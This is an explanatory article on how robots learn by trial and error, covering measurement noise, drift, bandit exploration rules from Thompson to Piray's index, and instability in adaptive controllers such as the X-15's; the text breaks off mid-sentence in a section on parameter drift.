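# Exploration, Noisy Sensing and Changing Environments in Robot Reinforcement Learning

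## How a robot learns by trial and error, and what noise and change do to it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from the consequences of its own actions. After each action the program receives a number, called the reward, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring more reward. In supervised learning, by contrast, people supply examples with the right answers. The reward measures only how well the chosen action went, so the program has to try other actions to find out whether they work better. A robot has to do this by moving a real body. Each attempt takes time, its sensors and motors make errors, and its surroundings may change before it has finished learning.

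Suppose a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to learn which of two grasps works better on a mug in a bin. It can pinch the rim from above or close its fingers around the body from the side.

### The learning loop

The *state* is the true situation: where the mug lies, how heavy and slippery it is, and how much the finger pads have worn. The robot has no direct access to the state, only an *observation*, which here is a camera image and a reading of the gap between the fingers. The *policy* is the rule that turns the observation into an *action*, one of the two grasps. The robot lifts, gets a reward of 1 if the mug is still in the gripper and 0 if it is not, and then repeats the loop.

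The robot in *The Feeling of Success* (2017) made such attempts without a human operator. It gripped an object with a randomly chosen force, lifted it, checked after two seconds whether it still held it, put it back at a random position and began the next trial. Each trial took about 60 seconds, so the dataset's 9,269 trials took roughly 154 hours of robot time.

Some tasks take several actions before any reward arrives. The *value* of an action is therefore the total reward that the robot can expect after taking it, with later rewards counting for less:

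r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the mug leans against the wall of the bin, and a grasp succeeds 80 percent of the time now but 95 percent of the time if the robot first nudges the mug into the open. With γ = 0.9, nudging first has a value of 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, which is more than the 0.8 for grasping immediately. With γ = 0.8, nudging first has a value of 0.76, so the robot should grasp immediately.

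The robot does not know these values and has to estimate them. Most of the methods in the field use some version of one rule:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × surprise

For a single grasp, the surprise is the reward minus the old estimate. If the robot rates the rim pinch at 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, a success (reward 1) moves the estimate to 0.55 and a failure (reward 0) moves it to 0.45. (In tasks with several steps, the discounted value of the next situation is added to the reward before the old estimate is subtracted.) A learning rate of 1/n on the nth attempt makes the estimate the average of all rewards so far. A constant learning rate gives each attempt less weight as it gets older.

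### Why the robot has to retry what looks worse

The rule changes the estimate of a grasp only when the robot uses that grasp. Suppose the rim pinch has a true success rate of 0.8 and the side grasp 0.6. The robot tries each once, keeps a plain average for each, and from then on always picks the one with the higher average. With probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the pinch fails on its one trial and the side grasp succeeds, so the averages are 0 and 1. Further attempts will pull the side grasp's average down towards 0.6, but after one success it can never reach 0, so the robot never pinches the rim again. About one robot in eight gets stuck this way, and each loses on average 20 successes per hundred attempts compared with always choosing the better grasp, a loss called its *regret*.

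*Exploitation* means picking the action currently estimated to be best, and *exploration* means choosing an action partly to learn from it. An attempt used for one is not available for the other. A crude compromise is to choose at random a fixed fraction of the time. In *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016), 6 to 14 robot arms made about 800,000 grasp attempts, and in the later stages they made one in ten decisions at random. The success rate, with random decisions included, rose from between 10 and 20 percent at the beginning to around 70 percent at the end.

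With the same fraction, the gripper over the mug would retry the neglected pinch once in twenty attempts, or about every twenty minutes at a minute per trial. If the side grasp were better by 0.2, these retries would lose one success per hundred attempts, compared with a possible loss of twenty without them. Statisticians have worked since 1933 on rules for choosing such retries more efficiently.

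In a *stationary* world, one whose rules stay the same, the robot could retry less and less as the averages settle. In a changing world it cannot, because a low estimate that was correct last month may be wrong today, and only another attempt will correct it.

### Five ways for robot and world to disagree

People often use "noise" for anything that makes a robot's experience unreliable. That runs together several problems with different remedies.

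*Measurement noise* is random error in what the robot observes, and it does not change the world itself. A camera system may place the mug two millimetres too far left on one attempt and one millimetre too far right on the next. Averaging n independent readings reduces the variance to 1/n of that of a single reading. *AutoDex* (2026) describes an automated cell that collects grasping data with 20 cameras. It compares estimates of an object's position and orientation from random subsets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 cameras with the estimate from all 20, and concludes that the redundancy of many views makes the estimate more reliable. Because the 20-camera estimate was the reference, the comparison could not reveal an error common to all the cameras.

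A *systematic sensing error* is in the same direction each time, so averaging does not remove it. The robots in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* at first counted a grasp as a success if the fingers had stopped more than 1 cm apart. This test often missed thin objects. A robot that learned from it alone could grasp a thin object perfectly a thousand times and still estimate, with high confidence, that its chance of success was near zero. The researchers therefore added a second test, in which the robot compared photographs of the bin taken before and after it dropped whatever it held.

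*Actuation error* is a difference between the action a robot commands and the action its body carries out. During the recording of *A dataset of 40K naturalistic 6-degree-of-freedom robotic grasp demonstrations* (2018), mechanical faults in the gripper, such as stripped gears, changed how the motor positions corresponded to the finger positions. The experimenters realigned the fingers by eye after such faults and periodically in between. Delay also causes actuation error, because the situation may have changed by the time a late command takes effect. A robot can partly compensate for these errors by watching while it moves. In the 800,000-grasp project, a controller that looked once and then moved to the chosen spot failed on 43 percent of its attempts, while one that kept correcting its motion from new images failed on 20 percent. Both used the same network architecture and training data.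 The researchers attributed the difference to moving objects and to variation in the motors and the shape of the gripper.

The remaining two concern change in the world, which for the learning program includes the robot's own body, because the program has to work with whatever fingers, motors and lenses the robot has. *Drift* is gradual change. The robot in *More Than a Feeling* (2018) had touch sensors with a soft gel surface, and as a gel wore down, the images it produced changed considerably. The researchers replaced the gels several times, and each replacement was a *change point*, a moment of abrupt change.

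In *Never Stop Learning*, Julian, Swanson and colleagues (2020) deliberately created change points for a robot arm that had learned from 580,000 recorded grasps and picked up a set of difficult test objects 86 percent of the time. Moving its gripper 5 cm sideways had no effect, but moving it 10 cm cut the success rate to between 43 and 47 percent. A bright halogen lamp at workspace level cut it to 31 or 32 percent. Transparent bottles, which are more a sensing problem than a change in the robot's body, cut it to 49 percent. The robot often closed its fingers where two bottles met, as if it could not distinguish the inside of a bottle from the outside.

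After retraining on 800 grasps under each new condition, the robot reached 98 percent with the shifted gripper, but only 66 percent with the bottles and 63 percent under the lamp. The comparison at best suggests that practice makes up for a changed body more easily than for poor sight, because the test runs were as short as 50 grasps and the results did not rise steadily with more practice.

### How far one surprise should move an estimate

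A robot can't tell from a single surprising score whether the reading was noisy or the world has changed. Suppose that it now scores each grasp on a continuous scale, by how firmly the gripper holds the mug, and that a grasp which has usually scored 8 scores 5. The reading may be bad, or the finger pads may have worn smooth, so that the grasp will now usually score about 5. The robot should barely change its estimate if the reading is bad, but should move it most of the way toward 5 if the pads have worn.

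The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity through unreliable readings, turns this into arithmetic. It assumes that the true firmness takes a small random step before each attempt, with variance v (the drift), and that each reading adds a random error with variance s (the noise). The filter keeps an estimate together with P, the variance of that estimate, meaning the squared error that it expects. The learning rate, here called the Kalman gain, is

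K = (P + v) / (P + v + s)

The denominator is the variance of the surprise, and the numerator is the part of that variance that comes from the estimate being wrong or out of date. So K is the share of the variance due to error in the estimate, and the remaining 1 − K is due to the sensor. After each attempt, P becomes (1 − K)(P + v).

Without drift, P shrinks with every reading and K shrinks with it. Starting from no prior knowledge, K is exactly 1/n, so the plain average is the right estimator for a stationary world. With drift, each step adds as much uncertainty as the next reading removes, and both settle at constant levels. Setting the new P equal to the old one gives P = sK, and putting that back into the formula for K gives

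K² + (v/s)K = v/s

K depends only on v/s, the ratio of drift to noise. If v equals s, the positive solution is K = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62, so the robot should move its estimate more than half of the way towards each new reading. If v is a hundredth of s, K is about 0.095, so the robot should move its estimate less than a tenth of the way.

Now put each gain in the wrong world. A learner with a fixed gain a settles at a mean squared error of

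((1 − a)²v + a²s) / (a(2 − a))

which gives the following, in units of the noise variance s:

| | Gain 0.62 | Gain 0.095 |
|---|---|---|
| Drift equal to noise | 0.62 | 4.57 |
| Drift a hundredth of noise | 0.45 | 0.095 |

In the quiet world, the fast learner responds too strongly to sensor errors. Its squared error is nearly five times what it could be, and one or two odd readings are enough to make the gripper switch between pinch and side grasp. The slow learner does even worse in the fast-changing world. Its squared error is 4.57, compared with 1.0 if it used only the last reading, because the readings it averages are mostly out of date.

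The same effect appears within minutes after a sudden jump. The estimate covers 90 percent of the jump within three attempts if the gain is 0.62, but needs about 23 if the gain is 0.095, and the robot acts on a largely outdated estimate in the meantime. No constant gain suits a world that stays the same for weeks and then jumps, which is why some methods detect the jump.

### Telling noise from change

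All this assumes that v and s are known, but a robot usually has to infer them from the same readings. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, explain that this is hard because drift and noise both make outcomes more variable. It is still possible because drift raises the correlation between successive outcomes, since a grasp that has become worse stays worse for a while, whereas noise lowers it.

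In the model above, this signature can be faint. Readings of a grasp rebound after a drop caused by a bad reading, but not after one caused by real deterioration. The correlation between consecutive differences in the readings is −s/(v + 2s), which is −0.33 when drift equals noise and −0.50 when drift is a hundredth of it. By a rough calculation, the robot needs on the order of a hundred readings to distinguish these values with any confidence. At a minute per grasp, that takes nearly two hours, during which v and s would have to stay constant.

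A learner that ignores either noise or change can adjust its learning rate in the wrong direction. In the simulations of Piray and Daw, a learner that could not represent noise attributed every increase in noise to faster change, and raised its learning rate when it should have lowered it. A learner that could not represent change mistook faster change for noise, and lowered its learning rate when it should have raised it. People seem prone to the first error. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, participants learned faster when outcomes changed more often, as they should, but more noise did not slow their learning overall. When change was slow, more noise sped up their learning, although the statistical evidence for this effect is modest.

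When a robot records only whether a grasp succeeded or failed, the variance of the outcome depends entirely on the success rate. At a success rate of 0.8, for example, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The robot therefore cannot estimate noise separately from the success rate. *Inferring the causes of noise from binary outcomes* notes that earlier models assumed continuous outcomes and handled yes-or-no data with ad hoc approximations. The gains calculated above are therefore safest to apply to continuous scores, such as firmness of grip.

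The distinction also affects which grasp to try next. While the robot uses the side grasp, its estimate of the pinch does not change, but the variance of that estimate grows by v with each attempt. When drift equals noise, ten attempts without a pinch raise the gain for the next pinch from 0.62 to 0.92, so the result of that pinch almost replaces the old estimate. When drift is a hundredth of noise, the gain rises only from 0.095 to 0.17, and the result changes the estimate only slightly.

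Piray (2026), in *Not all uncertainty is alike*, proves that, for a learner tracking a drifting option through noisy rewards, the value of the information from trying the option never falls as drift increases and never rises as noise increases. Drift and noise both add to uncertainty, so uncertainty alone is a poor reason to explore. In his simulations, a learner that could not represent noise explored the noisiest options 2.6 times as often as one that inferred both quantities. A gripper that could not represent noise would keep retrying a grasp with erratic readings, taking a minute each time and learning very little.

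## Choosing between options of unknown value, from 1933

The gripper with its two grasps is a small example of the *multi-armed bandit problem*. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, each with an unknown payout rate. On each turn the gambler pulls one lever, learns only what that machine pays, and tries to collect the largest total. A bandit is simpler than most robot tasks because pulling a lever does not change the choice the gambler faces next, whereas a robot that nudges a mug changes its own next problem. This simplicity has let mathematicians solve parts of the problem exactly and calculate the loss that no method can avoid.

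### Proportional choice and forced trials

William Thompson, of Yale's pathology department, was interested in how to act on data too limited for a firm conclusion. In *On the Likelihood that One Unknown Probability Exceeds Another*, Thompson (1933) started from P, the probability, given the results so far, that a first treatment is better than a second. The usual practice was to use both equally up to some cut-off and then drop one entirely. He proposed giving the first treatment to a fraction of individuals that rises with P, the simplest being P itself.

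The robot in the earlier example tried each grasp once, saw the pinch fail and the side grasp succeed, and never pinched again. Suppose it had started by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After those two trials, the probability that the pinch is the better grasp would be 1/6, so under Thompson's scheme the robot would pinch next with probability 1/6. If the side grasp then failed twice, this would rise to 2/5. A program doesn't need to calculate these probabilities. It can draw one plausible success rate for each grasp from the current probability distributions and use the grasp with the higher draw, which selects each grasp with exactly the probability that it is the better one. This procedure is called *Thompson sampling*, and researchers rediscovered it several times.

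The statistician Herbert Robbins gave the problem its modern form in a lecture in November 1951. In *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments* (Robbins, 1952), he imagined two coins of unknown bias and a payment of one dollar for each head. His first rule was to keep the same coin after a head and switch after a tail. If the robot applies this rule to the two grasps, with true success rates of 0.8 for the pinch and 0.6 for the side grasp, it switches after 20 percent of pinches and 40 percent of side grasps, so it spends two attempts in three on the pinch. It succeeds 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for choosing at random and 80 percent for always pinching. Robbins calculated that in the long run the rule earns at most 17.2 cents per toss less than always tossing the better coin. The worst case is when one coin never lands heads and the other does so 58.6 percent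 of the time. The loss per toss doesn't shrink with more tosses, because the rule uses only the result of the last one.

His second rule reduces the loss per toss to zero in the long run. The experimenter draws up two sparse lists of turns in advance, one for each option, and uses the listed option on those turns regardless of past results. On every other turn, the experimenter uses the option with the higher average. Suppose the forced turns are the powers of two, alternating between pinch and side grasp. The first thousand attempts then contain only ten forced turns. Both averages converge on the true success rates because the lists never end. The forced turns also become rarer, so the loss per attempt approaches zero. Control engineers later used the scheme under the name "certainty equivalence control with forcing", according to a memoir of Robbins from the National Academy of Sciences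 (2024).

The proof requires only that the forced turns' share of the total shrink toward zero, and it doesn't show how many to use. With powers of two, a robot whose first two pinches fail, which happens one time in 25, will usually keep preferring the side grasp until about attempt 256.

In the same lecture Robbins described a method, developed with Sutton Monro, for finding the setting of a treatment at which the average response reaches a target. After each noisy response, the method corrects the setting by a shrinking fraction of the error, much like the update rule for a grasp's estimated value. The fractions must add up to infinity, so that the setting can move any distance, while their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the effect of the noise dies out. Fractions of 1/n satisfy both conditions. A constant learning rate fails the second condition but, unlike shrinking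 fractions, keeps working when the environment drifts.

### The salary at which to give up an option

According to the mathematician Peter Whittle, Allied scientists in the Second World War found the bandit problem so hard that someone suggested dropping it over Germany to waste German scientists' time too. It is hard because the best choice now depends on everything the robot might later learn about every option. If the robot's knowledge of each option can be in any of ten states, two options have 100 combinations and ten options have ten billion.

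John Gittins and a colleague first published a way round this in 1974, and Gittins set it out again in 1979. When rewards are discounted, each option gets an index based only on its own record, and always choosing the option with the highest index is optimal. This replaces one enormous problem with a much smaller one for each option. *Gittins Index, Pandora's Box, and Miller's Model of Learning* (2021) notes that it was not obvious beforehand that such an index existed.

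Suppose a robot has only one type of grasp, and at each step can either try it or stop for good and receive a fixed reward on every step from then on. The robot should stop immediately if the fixed reward is high, but if it is low the robot should keep grasping for a while, since it can still stop later if the results are poor. The *Gittins index* of the grasp is the fixed reward at which stopping immediately is just as good as continuing.

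For example, suppose a new grasp either always works or never works, and the probability that it works is 0.2. One trial settles the matter. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total, and a salary of λ is worth 10λ. Trying the grasp first is worth

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 10λ

because a failure means that the robot starts drawing the salary one step late. The two values are equal at λ = 0.71. The robot should therefore try the doubtful grasp rather than use a familiar one that works 70 percent of the time, even though the doubtful one has only a 20 percent chance of lifting the mug. The difference between the index and the expected reward, here 0.51, is the *exploration bonus*. With a discount of 0.5 the index is only 0.33, because the robot has less future in which to use what it learns.

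Discounting can also make it optimal never to learn whether an option is better. If the familiar grasp works 75 percent of the time, the robot should never try the new one, even though there is a 0.2 probability that the new one is perfect. Robbins's forced trials would eventually have found a perfect grasp, but they would lower the robot's expected discounted reward.

The index is hard to calculate for most options. *Gittins Allocation Indices*, part of a survey of reinforcement learning, describes published tables that give the index for yes-or-no rewards with certain discounts, based on the number of trials and successes. The sampling method in *A Sampling-Based Method for Gittins Index Approximation* (2023) took about ten times as long for continuous rewards with Gaussian noise as for yes-or-no rewards.

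The theorem also requires that each option stay unchanged while the robot uses another, and that choosing one option not affect the others. A robot that must carry out a sequence of actions violates the second condition almost immediately. In *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems*, Duff and Barto describe optimal learning in such general decision problems as intractable and propose approximating parts of them with bandits. Engineers designing self-adjusting controllers also had to act and learn at the same time, a problem Alexander Feldbaum called dual control.

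### How little regret is possible

Robbins had shown that the average loss per attempt can go to zero, but the total loss might still grow quickly. Three decades later Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, found the slowest possible growth. Their bound applies to any rule that performs reasonably well whatever the true success rates are. (Always pinching has no regret at all if the pinch happens to be better, so the bound has to exclude rules that merely guess right.) After a large number t of attempts, such a rule must have tried the worse grasp about

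ln t / KL

times or more, on average. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly results from the worse grasp rule out the possibility that it is as good as the better one. For success rates of 0.6 and 0.8,

KL = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) = 0.105

The logarithm comes from balancing the loss from testing the side grasp against the loss from dropping it wrongly. If the side grasp were at least as good as the pinch, the chance that m trials would make it look like a 0.6 grasp is roughly e^(−m × KL). Dropping it wrongly would cause a loss proportional to the number of remaining attempts, so the robot needs to reduce that chance to about 1 in t, which takes m = ln t / KL trials.

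For the two grasps, this comes to about 110 side grasps in 100,000 attempts, or 22 lost successes. A robot following the fixed-fraction rule, which keeps using the side grasp in one attempt out of twenty, loses about 1,000. But at a minute per attempt, 100,000 attempts take more than two months. The formula describes long-run growth, and in the first few hundred attempts a fixed fraction can do just as well.

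Options with similar success rates cause more regret in the long run because they are hard to tell apart. If the side grasp succeeds with probability 0.75, each mistake adds only a quarter as much regret, but KL falls to 0.0074 and the unavoidable regret grows about three and a half times as fast.

### Options that change while the robot leaves them alone

The logarithmic bound assumes fixed success rates. If the finger pads wear and the lighting shifts, a robot has to keep checking the grasps it has neglected, and its regret grows in proportion to time. The Gittins index also fails, because a grasp's index may be out of date after a month without use.

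In 1988 Whittle named this problem *restless bandits* and replaced permanent retirement in the thought experiment with a choice at each step. The robot either uses the option or leaves it alone and receives a subsidy, while the option goes on changing. The *Whittle index* is the subsidy at which the two choices are equally good. It measures how much the robot loses by leaving a grasp alone for one step, including the effect of its information about that grasp getting older.

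Choosing the option with the highest Whittle index is not always optimal. Finding the optimal policy for restless bandits is PSPACE-hard. Nobody knows an efficient method for problems this hard, and few researchers expect to find one. So even when the rates of drift and noise are known, choosing between drifting options usually requires an approximation.

### A bonus that needs only a count

Other researchers gave up exact optimality in favor of rules that are easy to calculate. They assigned each option an *upper confidence bound* (UCB), an estimate of how good the option could plausibly be, and used the option with the highest bound. Nothing is lost if that option is good, and if it is poor, the new results lower its bound.

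As Chan (2020), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, explains, the bounds of the 1980s achieved the minimum regret but required the statistician to specify the family of distributions from which the rewards came. In 1987 Lai, in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, simplified these rules and found in simulations that they also performed well over moderate numbers of trials. *Sample mean based index policies with O(logn) regret* (1995) used simpler indices based on averages. In 2002 Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer published the best-known version, UCB1, which requires only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. After t attempts in all, of which n used a given option, the score of that option is

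mean + √(2 ln t / n)

Suppose that after 1,000 attempts one grasp has a mean of 0.70 from 900 trials, and another has a mean of 0.50 from 100 trials. The bonuses are √(13.8/900) = 0.12 and √(13.8/100) = 0.37, so the scores are 0.82 and 0.87, and the robot tries the second grasp. If that grasp keeps succeeding half the time, its score stays higher for about 33 more attempts, roughly half an hour of robot time, before the robot returns to the first grasp.

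The form of the bonus comes from an inequality for averages of bounded rewards. The probability that a mean from n trials is too low by more than √(2 ln t / n) is at most 1/t⁴, so the robot is very unlikely to give up a good grasp because of bad luck. Once a grasp that is worse than the best by Δ has had more than 8 ln t / Δ² trials, twice its bonus is less than Δ, and the robot will choose it only if an average is badly misleading. The number of wasted trials therefore grows logarithmically, as in the Lai–Robbins bound.

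But the constant is much larger. With a gap of 0.2, this argument guarantees only that at most about 2,300 of 100,000 trials are wasted, compared with the 110 that are unavoidable. UCB1 also explores too much in the worked choice above. It immediately tries the grasp that has succeeded 50 times in 100 trials, although that grasp is very unlikely to be better than the one that has succeeded 630 times in 900. If it starts by treating all success rates as equally likely, Thompson sampling would choose the weaker grasp less than once in 10,000 attempts. UCB1 chooses it because its bonus depends only on the number of trials and has to be large enough for every possible distribution of rewards between 0 and 1.

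UCB1 also averages each option's rewards over the entire past, which suits a stationary world. Later variants for changing worlds use a sliding window or restart the averages.

### Whether uncertainty should prompt exploration

Thompson sampling and the UCB rules explore an option more when its value is more uncertain. But Piray proved that the value of exploring a drifting option never falls as drift increases and never rises as noise increases. His proofs define the exploration bonus using the retirement salary, as Gittins did.

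The proof for noise compares two robots with the same drifting grasp, one with clean readings of its firmness and one with noisy readings. The first robot can add random numbers to its readings to make them as noisy as the second robot's, and then follow any rule for retiring that the second might use. It can therefore do at least as well as the second robot, so the salary at which it would give up the grasp is at least as high.

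The proof for drift depends on the robot's freedom to keep a good grasp and abandon a bad one. Suppose the salary is worth a firmness of 8 and the robot estimates the grasp at 7. If the next reading can move the estimate only to 6 or 8, it gains the robot nothing, because retiring is at least as good in either case. If the reading can move the estimate to 4 or 10 with equal probability, the robot retires on 8 in the first case and keeps a grasp worth 10 in the second, for an average of 9. A wider spread of possible estimates is therefore worth more. At every step, drift widens the spread and leaves more uncertainty for later readings to resolve. The proof combines these effects by working backwards from the last step.

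Both theorems hold the current uncertainty fixed, so the noise result compares a clean and a noisy option that have the same variance P before the trial. In practice, noise also makes P larger because each reading removes less uncertainty, and a larger P raises the bonus. A noisy option can therefore still deserve more exploration than a clean one, though less than its uncertainty alone would suggest.

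Because the retirement salary takes long numerical calculations, Piray derived an approximate exploration bonus that a program can calculate directly:

½(P + v)S / √(1 + (π/8)(P + v)S²)

Here v is the variance of the drift per step, and S is a factor that falls as noise or drift increases. In a simulation with a discount of 0.95 and v = 4, S is about 0.29 for a noise variance of 9 and 0.15 for a noise variance of 900. If P + v is 25 for both options, the bonus is 2.7 for the less noisy option and 1.7 for the noisier one.

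He compared this index with other methods on four options over 200 steps. In the first test, all four options had the same drift variance, but two had a noise variance of 9 and two had 900. In the second, the noise was equal, but two options had a drift variance of 1 and two had 100. In the third, both drift and noise differed, over a narrower range. Every method knew the true variances and used the same Kalman filter, so the methods differed only in how they explored. The UCB rule was a Bayesian version that adds a multiple of √(P + v) to the estimate, not UCB1. The numbers are average discounted regrets over 1,000 runs, and lower is better.

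| Method | Noise differs | Drift differs | Both differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exploring | 85 | 323 | 59 |
| Thompson sampling | 105 | 142 | 57 |
| Bayesian UCB, multiplier 2 | 100 | 139 | 47 |
| Bayesian UCB, multiplier 1 | 82 | 105 | 41 |
| Bayesian UCB, multiplier 0.5 | 79 | 119 | 44 |
| Gittins index | 74 | 125 | 43 |
| Whittle index | 75 | 107 | 39 |
| Piray's index | 74 | 103 | 39 |

When only the noise differed, Thompson sampling and the standard UCB rule (multiplier 2) did worse than a robot that never explored. When the drift differed, never exploring was by far the worst policy. An engineer who responded to erratic results by exploring less would do well in the first case and very badly in the second.

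The table also suggests that much of UCB's loss in the first test came from the size of its bonuses rather than from ignoring the source of the uncertainty. For an option in constant use, P + v settles at 8.3 with the lower noise and at 62 with the higher. With a multiplier of 2, UCB then adds 5.8 to the clean option and 15.8 to the noisy one, so the robot will choose the noisy option even when it expects up to 10 less from it. Piray's formula adds 1.1 and 3.7. With a multiplier of 0.5, UCB adds nearly the same amounts, 1.4 and 3.9, and its regret falls from 100 to 79.

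UCB still did worse than Piray's index at every multiplier he tried in that test. The best of these multipliers was 0.5 when noise differed and 1 when drift differed, so an engineer would have to know the kind of uncertainty to choose one. Piray used the same constant of ½ in all three tests.

A real robot also has to estimate the drift and noise. Piray produced the learner that explored the noisiest options 2.6 times as often by fixing its noise estimate at the starting value. The increase was about 3.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from roughly 2 to 6 percent of choices. The fixed estimate moves the learning rate in the wrong direction, but it does not reverse the effect of noise on exploration, because noise also increases P, and therefore exploration, for a learner with correct estimates.

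These results come entirely from simulations. The theorems concern the retirement salary, which is the value of a single option considered alone. When several options drift while unused, choosing the one with the highest salary is no longer optimal, so the theorems do not prove that an optimal robot would explore less in a noisier world. Piray could calculate the optimum for two drifting options, and his index was statistically indistinguishable from it in all six cases he tried. With four or more drifting options, he could compare the index only with other approximations, and he has no bound on its error.

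The model also assumes that values change by small Gaussian steps, so it does not fit the abrupt changes caused by a stripped gear or a new finger pad. Piray leaves the extension to such changes as an open question. The model assumes Gaussian noise in the rewards as well, which is wrong for a grasp that either succeeds or fails.

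## Self-adjusting controllers that drifted into instability, 1958 to 1990

The engineers who built self-adjusting controllers in the 1950s had a harder problem than the bandit theorists, because their machines kept moving while the controllers learned. A bad setting could make an aircraft oscillate until it broke up, whereas a gripper that tries the wrong grasp drops a mug and starts again.

A controller compares a measurement with a command and drives a motor or a rudder to make the measurement match the command. Its behaviour depends on a few numbers, its *parameters*, such as how hard to push for each degree of error. Fixed parameters suit a machine that stays the same, but an aircraft's response changes in flight because a rudder has far less effect in the thin air at high altitude than near the ground. In *adaptive control*, the controller uses the errors it observes to change its own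 parameters during operation. The parameters define its policy, and each error is the surprise used to correct them.

### The MIT rule

In 1958 Philip Whitaker and colleagues at MIT proposed a simple way to make the corrections. The designer first writes a *reference model*, a simulated machine that responds to commands in the ideal way. The error e is the real machine's output y minus the model's output yₘ. The controller then changes each parameter θ in the direction that reduces the squared error:

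dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ

The constant γ sets the learning rate.

Take a controller with one parameter, which multiplies the command r before it reaches a machine that obeys y″ + y′ + y = θr. The right value of θ is 1, and the rule becomes dθ/dt = −γyₘe. With a constant command, yₘ settles at r. Small deviations from the right setting then grow or shrink as eˢᵗ, where s solves

s³ + s² + s + γr² = 0

They die out only if γr² is less than 1. With γ = 0.1, the controller learns smoothly for any command up to about 3.2, but at 3.5 it produces a growing oscillation.

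The command appears squared because a larger command increases both the error and the correction made for each unit of error. The effective learning rate is therefore γr², which the engineer does not set. The machine also takes a second or more to respond to a new θ, and by then the rule has made further corrections for an error that earlier ones were already removing. An engineer who tested only small commands would have had no warning. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) includes the unpredictable failure of the MIT rule among the reasons practitioners were right to distrust adaptive control.

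### Steering and probing with the same action

In 1960 the Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum described the problem of *dual control*, in which each action a controller takes both steers the machine and produces data about how the machine responds.

Consider a motor that moves a joint by bu when it receives the command u, plus random error with variance s. The controller estimates b at 1, with variance P = 1, and wants a movement of 1. Its expected squared miss is

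(u − 1)² + Pu² + s

The common shortcut, *certainty equivalence*, is to act as if the estimate were true, which gives u = 1 and an expected squared miss of 1 + s. A cautious controller minimises the whole expression, which gives u = 0.5 and an expected squared miss of 0.5 + s. But the smaller command yields less information. If s = 1, the variance of the estimate falls to 0.5 after the full command and only to 0.8 after the cautious one.

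If b changes over time, a cautious controller can become more and more cautious. As its uncertainty about b grows, it makes smaller movements, learns less from them, and becomes more uncertain, until it hardly moves the joint. A dual controller avoids this by including future errors in the calculation, so it sometimes pushes harder than is best for the current movement. Feldbaum showed that working backwards from the last step gives the optimal commands in principle, but the calculation has to cover every state of knowledge the controller might reach, which is too much for most machines.

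Most adaptive controllers therefore used certainty equivalence and did not probe deliberately. They learned only what the ordinary commands and disturbances happened to reveal.

### What the controller did in the X-15 accident

One of the three X-15 rocket planes, which NASA flew from 1959 to 1968, had an adaptive controller that continuously probed the aircraft's response. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the controller raised its gain, the strength of its response to an error, until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability. It then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a preset size. The gain at which oscillation begins depends on how strongly the control surfaces act on the aircraft, so the controller could adapt to altitude and speed without measuring the air.

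NASA used the system on 65 flights, at altitudes up to 354,200 feet. The aircraft responded almost identically at nearly all flight conditions, and the designers had not needed accurate knowledge of its aerodynamics. According to the same report, the system had two serious faults. Pilot commands and spurious signals sometimes lowered the gain at a bad moment, and the gain sometimes rose above its critical value, which made the aircraft's motions diverge.

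On 15 November 1967 this X-15 broke up in flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Later writers often cite the crash as a failure of adaptive control. Nguyen's *Adaptive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems with Unmodeled Dynamics Revisited* links the crash to an instability "in the early 1960's", several years before the crash happened. The caption of Edwards Air Force Base's photo *X-15 in flight* cites a NASA report for the claim that the aircraft crashed "due to a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller".

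The investigations attribute less of the accident to the controller. According to NASA (2015), the trouble began when a commercial motor in an experiment on the wing caused electrical arcing at high altitude, which disturbed the guidance and control electronics. One of the main flight instruments, modified for another scientific purpose, did not show which mode it was in, and the article calls this a primary contributing factor. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014) conclude in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* that the failures in the electrical, control and instrument systems also affected the pilot's decisions. The aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet, near Mach 5.

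The controller mattered most after the aircraft had come out of its spin. The controller then went into a *limit cycle*, an oscillation that sustains itself at a steady size. According to NASA, this prevented the aircraft from recovering in pitch. The aircraft kept diving into denser air until it broke up.

The X-15's controller contributed to the accident but did not start it. Its fault also differed from those that theorists studied in the 1980s. The controller adjusted its gains according to the size of an oscillation and did not separately estimate the aircraft's properties, so it had no estimates that could drift. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, describe the accident as the only fatal one to that date involving a crewed aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

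### Bursting

Controllers that do estimate a machine's properties can fail after working well for a long time. A simple example is a machine that obeys

ẏ + cy = bu

Here y could be the speed of a robot's joint, u the motor voltage, b the strength of the motor and c the friction. If the voltage is constant, the speed settles at

y = (b/c)u

A joint with b = c = 1 settles at a speed of 1 for a voltage of 1. So does a joint with b = c = 0.1, though it takes ten times as long. Data collected after the speed has settled determine only the ratio b/c.

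An estimator for a machine that may change has to discount old data, for the same reason that a robot in a changing world needs a constant learning rate. The early data, recorded while the joint was speeding up, distinguished b from c. As those data lose weight, the recent data still fix the ratio of the two estimates, but measurement noise determines the size of the estimates. They can drift to 0.5 and 0.5, or to 0.2 and 0.2, and still predict the speed correctly.

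Now let the controller act as if the estimates b̂ and ĉ were true. It wants the speed to approach the command r according to ẏ = a(r − y), so it applies the voltage

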